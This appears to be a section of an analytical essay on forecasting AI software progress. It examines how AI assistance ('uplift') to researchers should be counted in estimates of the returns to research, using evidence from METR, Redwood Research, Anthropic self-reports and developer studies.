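Retraining makes large jumps slightly more likely, which seems odd. One possible reason is that r falls in the paper's model as software approaches its limits, so progress eventually slows in every simulation, and retraining softens that slowdown. The differences may also be chance, since the paper's main results for the model without retraining are 57% and 18% in the first two rows instead of 56% and 17%.

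The variant also assumes that a doubling of efficiency helps a short training run as much as a long one. If new methods work best in large runs, as the Transformer did, they would save less as runs shrank. Software efficiency would then have to double more than once for each halving of training time, and retraining would slow the acceleration more than these results suggest.

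## AI assistance as uncounted labour since 2024

A researcher who uses an AI coding tool still adds only one to headcount, however much more she gets done. Until about 2024 this hardly mattered, because the tools did little. Since then, headcount has understated the growth of research labour, so a forecaster who divides recent software progress by headcount growth gets an r that is too high.

### What to add to the headcount

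To correct the count, a forecaster needs to know how much faster staff would have to work without AI to achieve what they now achieve with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this factor serial labour acceleration ("uplift" below). If uplift is 1.5, managers would be equally happy to keep their AI tools or to swap them for employees who think, write and hold meetings 1.5 times as fast.

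The post distinguishes this from parallel labour acceleration, which is how many times larger the staff would have to be. That number is higher because of the parallel penalty.

Companies tend to publish other measures, most of which come out higher. One is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Suppose an engineer used to spend an hour drawing one chart and now spends an hour getting ten from an AI. The ten would have taken her ten hours by hand, so this measure gives a tenfold speed-up. But she has only gained nine charts that she didn't think were worth drawing by hand. A reader of Redwood Research's blog makes this objection to any measure that ignores how AI changes the work a company chooses to do.

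The share of code written by AI is even harder to interpret. Redwood Research guessed that if AI writes 90% of the code, the true gain would be less than twofold, rather than the tenfold that the share might suggest, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. Writing code is also only part of the job. If a researcher spends 40% of her week on code and AI makes that part ten times as fast, she finishes a week's work in 64% of the time, an uplift of about 1.6. Other parts of the process can also become bottlenecks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more.

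Output per engineer has a similar problem because it measures volume. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic surveyed its staff in spring 2026, they estimated their productivity gain at about half that.

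### Evidence from software developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers and found that AI tools made them 19% slower. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster. If the METR result also applied at AI companies, uplift there was no higher than 1 at that time, and most of its growth since 2024 came later. METR's May 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think that such figures are hard to interpret but that the upward trend is clear.

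He and colleagues have better data on the period in between. They followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes accepted into the team's shared code) per engineer within a year. Developers could use commercial AI tools without limit. The researchers used the tools' logs to date each developer's first AI use, then compared that person's output before and after. To remove company-wide trends, they subtracted the change in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

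Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09, but this increase also includes the effects of everything besides AI that changed at the company. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and continued to grow as they used it more. After removing the calendar trend, the main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods, which compare each developer only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give average factors of 1.14 and 1.18. Neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level, and He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

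By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. A forecaster who took that to mean a tenfold uplift would have put the uplift at nearly seven times the main estimate.

Even 1.46 may overstate the uplift. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Average spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Nobody measured the value of the extra code, although the typical change became larger and the share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise.

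He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case. The gain was much larger in code repositories created since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, which could be due to chance). AI laboratories have a lot of new code, so their engineers might gain more than this company's did, but their researchers also spend time waiting for experiments.

### What AI companies report about themselves

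All the published figures from inside AI laboratories are self-reported. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that by August over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, including 26% at AL4, and that none had reached AL5.

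To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. As Tadepalli notes, Anthropic weighted the categories by staff time but published only the totals.

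The 26% can't be converted into an uplift. If AI had taken over 26% of a fixed workload without using any staff time, people would have had 74% of the work left, and uplift would be 1.35. But people still supervise AL4 work, which lowers the figure, and they also save time on AL3 work, which raises it. The tasks came from July 2026, so they may include work that staff took on only because AI had reduced the effort involved.

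Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any given time in August. No estimate of uplift based on what people achieve supports the almost sevenfold increase in labour implied by adding these agents to Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. It is also unclear how much compute the agents use. EconoTimes reported that AI-driven research took 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July, but Raj and Mint report that 12% of the compute for AI-driven research went to safety work.

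OpenAI's clearest public figure also concerns compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so it was at most 1% at the start. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary mentions a further OpenAI update on automating research in early September but gives no measurement of uplift from it.

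The only public number from a laboratory that resembles uplift comes from Anthropic's staff survey. In April 2026, the company reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The Redwood Research post considers a true uplift of 4 very unlikely, and criticises Anthropic for not publishing the survey question or explaining how seriously staff took it. The post's low-confidence guess is 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

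Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports a more cautious judgement from Anthropic's August risk report. The company says AI has made its research significantly faster, but does not believe the work is moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

That doesn't limit uplift to 2, because faster staff still have to share the same chips. The Redwood Research post gives labour a weight of 0.55 in algorithmic research, so doubling the pace of that research would take an uplift of about 3.5. Doubling overall AI progress would take 5.3, because the post attributes a third of that progress to larger training runs. Anthropic thinks doubling overall progress would need roughly ten times its current uplift. If that means ten times the 4 in its survey, or 40, the same formula implies a labour weight of only about 0.25. The post's author considers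 Anthropic's estimate far too high, but that weight matches the broader version of Ho and Whitfill's calculation from OpenAI's budget.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies combine several kinds of evidence, including randomised comparisons, staff surveys and records of how researchers spend their time. It warns that benchmark scores may not translate into productivity because AI can be difficult to fit into real work.

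### How much this lowers r

If uplift rose from 1.0 to 1.5 over two years, it would add ln(1.5)/2, or 0.20 log points a year, to the growth of research labour. Tadepalli's central value for that growth would rise from 0.86 to 1.06, and the estimate of r would fall from 1.07 to 0.87, below the threshold for acceleration.

This calculation treats a 1.5-fold uplift as equivalent to 1.5 times as many staff. But uplift measures speed, so on Tadepalli's headcount scale it should add 0.20/λ a year. The table gives r for several values of uplift, assuming uplift rose from 1.0 to each value over two years. The last two rows show how much a poor measure of uplift can distort the result.

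| Uplift at the end of two years | Treated as extra staff | Treated as speed, λ = 0.7 | Treated as speed, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14, lowest estimate from He and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 1.46, main estimate from He and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 1.55, guess by Redwood Research | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 2, top of the range in METR's survey | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 4, Anthropic's staff survey | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
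| 8, lines of code at Anthropic | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Speed gains therefore affect the estimate in two opposite ways. If future AI workers become faster as software improves, r should be higher than an estimate based on headcount alone. If AI has already made human researchers faster, part of past progress came from that speed, and r should be lower. With an uplift of 1.5 and λ at 0.4, r falls from 1.07 to 0.67. The earlier correction for faster AI workers, with q at one-third, then raises it to 1.01, compared with 1.60 without any past uplift.

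The timing of the uplift also affects r. If the whole rise to 1.5 happened in a single year, labour grew by 1.27 log points in that year, and r is 0.73 even when uplift counts only as extra staff. That figure would probably understate r, since software takes time to respond to a sudden increase in research labour.

Uplift makes less difference when compute has a large weight. With Ho and Whitfill's compute weight of two-thirds, the extra 0.20 log points of labour raise the growth of research input by only 0.07, which lowers their r from 0.96 to 0.90 and their fixed-compute value from 0.32 to 0.30.

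A forecaster can also count AI help by the compute that runs it. Cunningham and colleagues do this by defining research effort as a combination of researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI assistants, each weighted by its share of spending. If AI assistants accounted for 3% of research spending on average, a 100-fold increase in their compute over six months would add about 0.14 log points to research effort, or 0.28 at a yearly rate. This method misses improvements in what the AI achieves with each unit of compute. A separate allowance for uplift would capture them, but would also count the compute twice.

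### Whether software progress sped up too

One objection is that correcting only the labour figure makes r too low, because if AI has been helping researchers, software should also have improved faster. With labour growing by 1.06 log points a year, software would have had to improve by 1.14 log points a year instead of 0.92 (3.1-fold instead of 2.5-fold) for r to return to 1.07.

If r is 1.07, the standard model predicts that increase once software has adjusted to the extra labour. Current measurements can't detect it, because published estimates of software progress range from about twofold a year to several tens of times.

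Whether to correct for uplift depends on the years that the software estimate covers. Tadepalli assumes that AI supplied only a small share of research input. This is reasonable for the estimates of training efficiency that end in 2023. It is less certain for the estimate of running costs, which covers April 2024 to November 2025, because many developers were already using AI heavily by the end of that period. A forecaster who uses a still more recent rate should add uplift in full. For example, if software grows tenfold a year, Tadepalli's labour figure gives an r of 2.68, but this falls to 2.17 after including an uplift that rose to 1.5 over two years.

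Some of the apparent acceleration may have nothing to do with researchers' productivity. Mythos Preview looked far ahead of the earlier trend, but *over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of that jump, suggests that the model may have been much larger than its predecessors. If so, progress could slow again as compute growth returns to its usual pace. The analysis also warns that Anthropic's internal tests may have made the gain look larger than independent tests would. Any improvement that came from a larger training run should be attributed to growth in compute and doesn't justify a higher estimate of software progress.

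### Calculating AI's contribution from its abilities

Some forecasters estimate AI's contribution from what the systems can do, rather than measuring uplift and adding it to headcount. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the same formulas before and after full automation, so in the model AI can contribute to research while people still do most of it. Automated coding makes experiments faster to set up, and better research taste helps a laboratory get more out of each one. The model combines both with the supply of compute for experiments, so extra coding labour becomes less useful as that compute runs short.

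To forecast when AI will fully automate coding, the model starts from METR's trend in time horizons. It then adjusts for slower growth in labour and compute, and for AI assistance speeding up research. The forecasters think AI was probably already having some effect in late 2025, but say the size of that effect is unclear. The model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model did. A significant part of the difference comes from assuming that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. The forecasters acknowledge that many of the model's other settings are also guesses.

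Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a small improvement in AI raises research effort. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Their condition for acceleration without more compute or human labour has three parts:

1. Software and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
2. Each log point of software progress adds about 6.5 points to the ECI. This figure comes from the effect of training compute and assumes that software has the same effect.
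3. One more ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The condition would hold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume no clear uplift at the start, and at the end they use the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's survey, which they consider very likely too high. A fourfold uplift spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Redwood Research's guess of a 1.55-fold uplift gives less than 3% per point.

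These are averages, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each point's effect to be growing. If uplift had reached only 1.5 after the first ten points and then risen to 4 over the last six, each of those six would have been worth 16%, just above the threshold.

They also describe a way to estimate the effect from spending. The percentage gain from one ECI point equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by a factor that measures how useful better AI is compared with more of it. They derive a range of 0.15 to 0.3 for this factor from two older studies. Even at the top of that range, laboratories would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI to get a 15% gain per point. At the bottom of the range, no share would be large enough. Those studies used different tasks and models, so the range is only a rough guide.

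Uncounted labour can also change this model's result. Cunningham and colleagues pair a software estimate from 2024 with input growth that leaves out most of the recent rise in AI assistance, so the two are at least consistent. If a forecaster updates only the software rate, from threefold to tenfold a year, the estimate of r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% per point to about 7%. The 9% figure would then imply that acceleration was already possible. But if research effort quadrupled between February 2025 and April 2026, it grew by about 1.2 log points a year on top of the growth in staff and compute. Including this extra growth returns r to 1.0 and the threshold to 15%.
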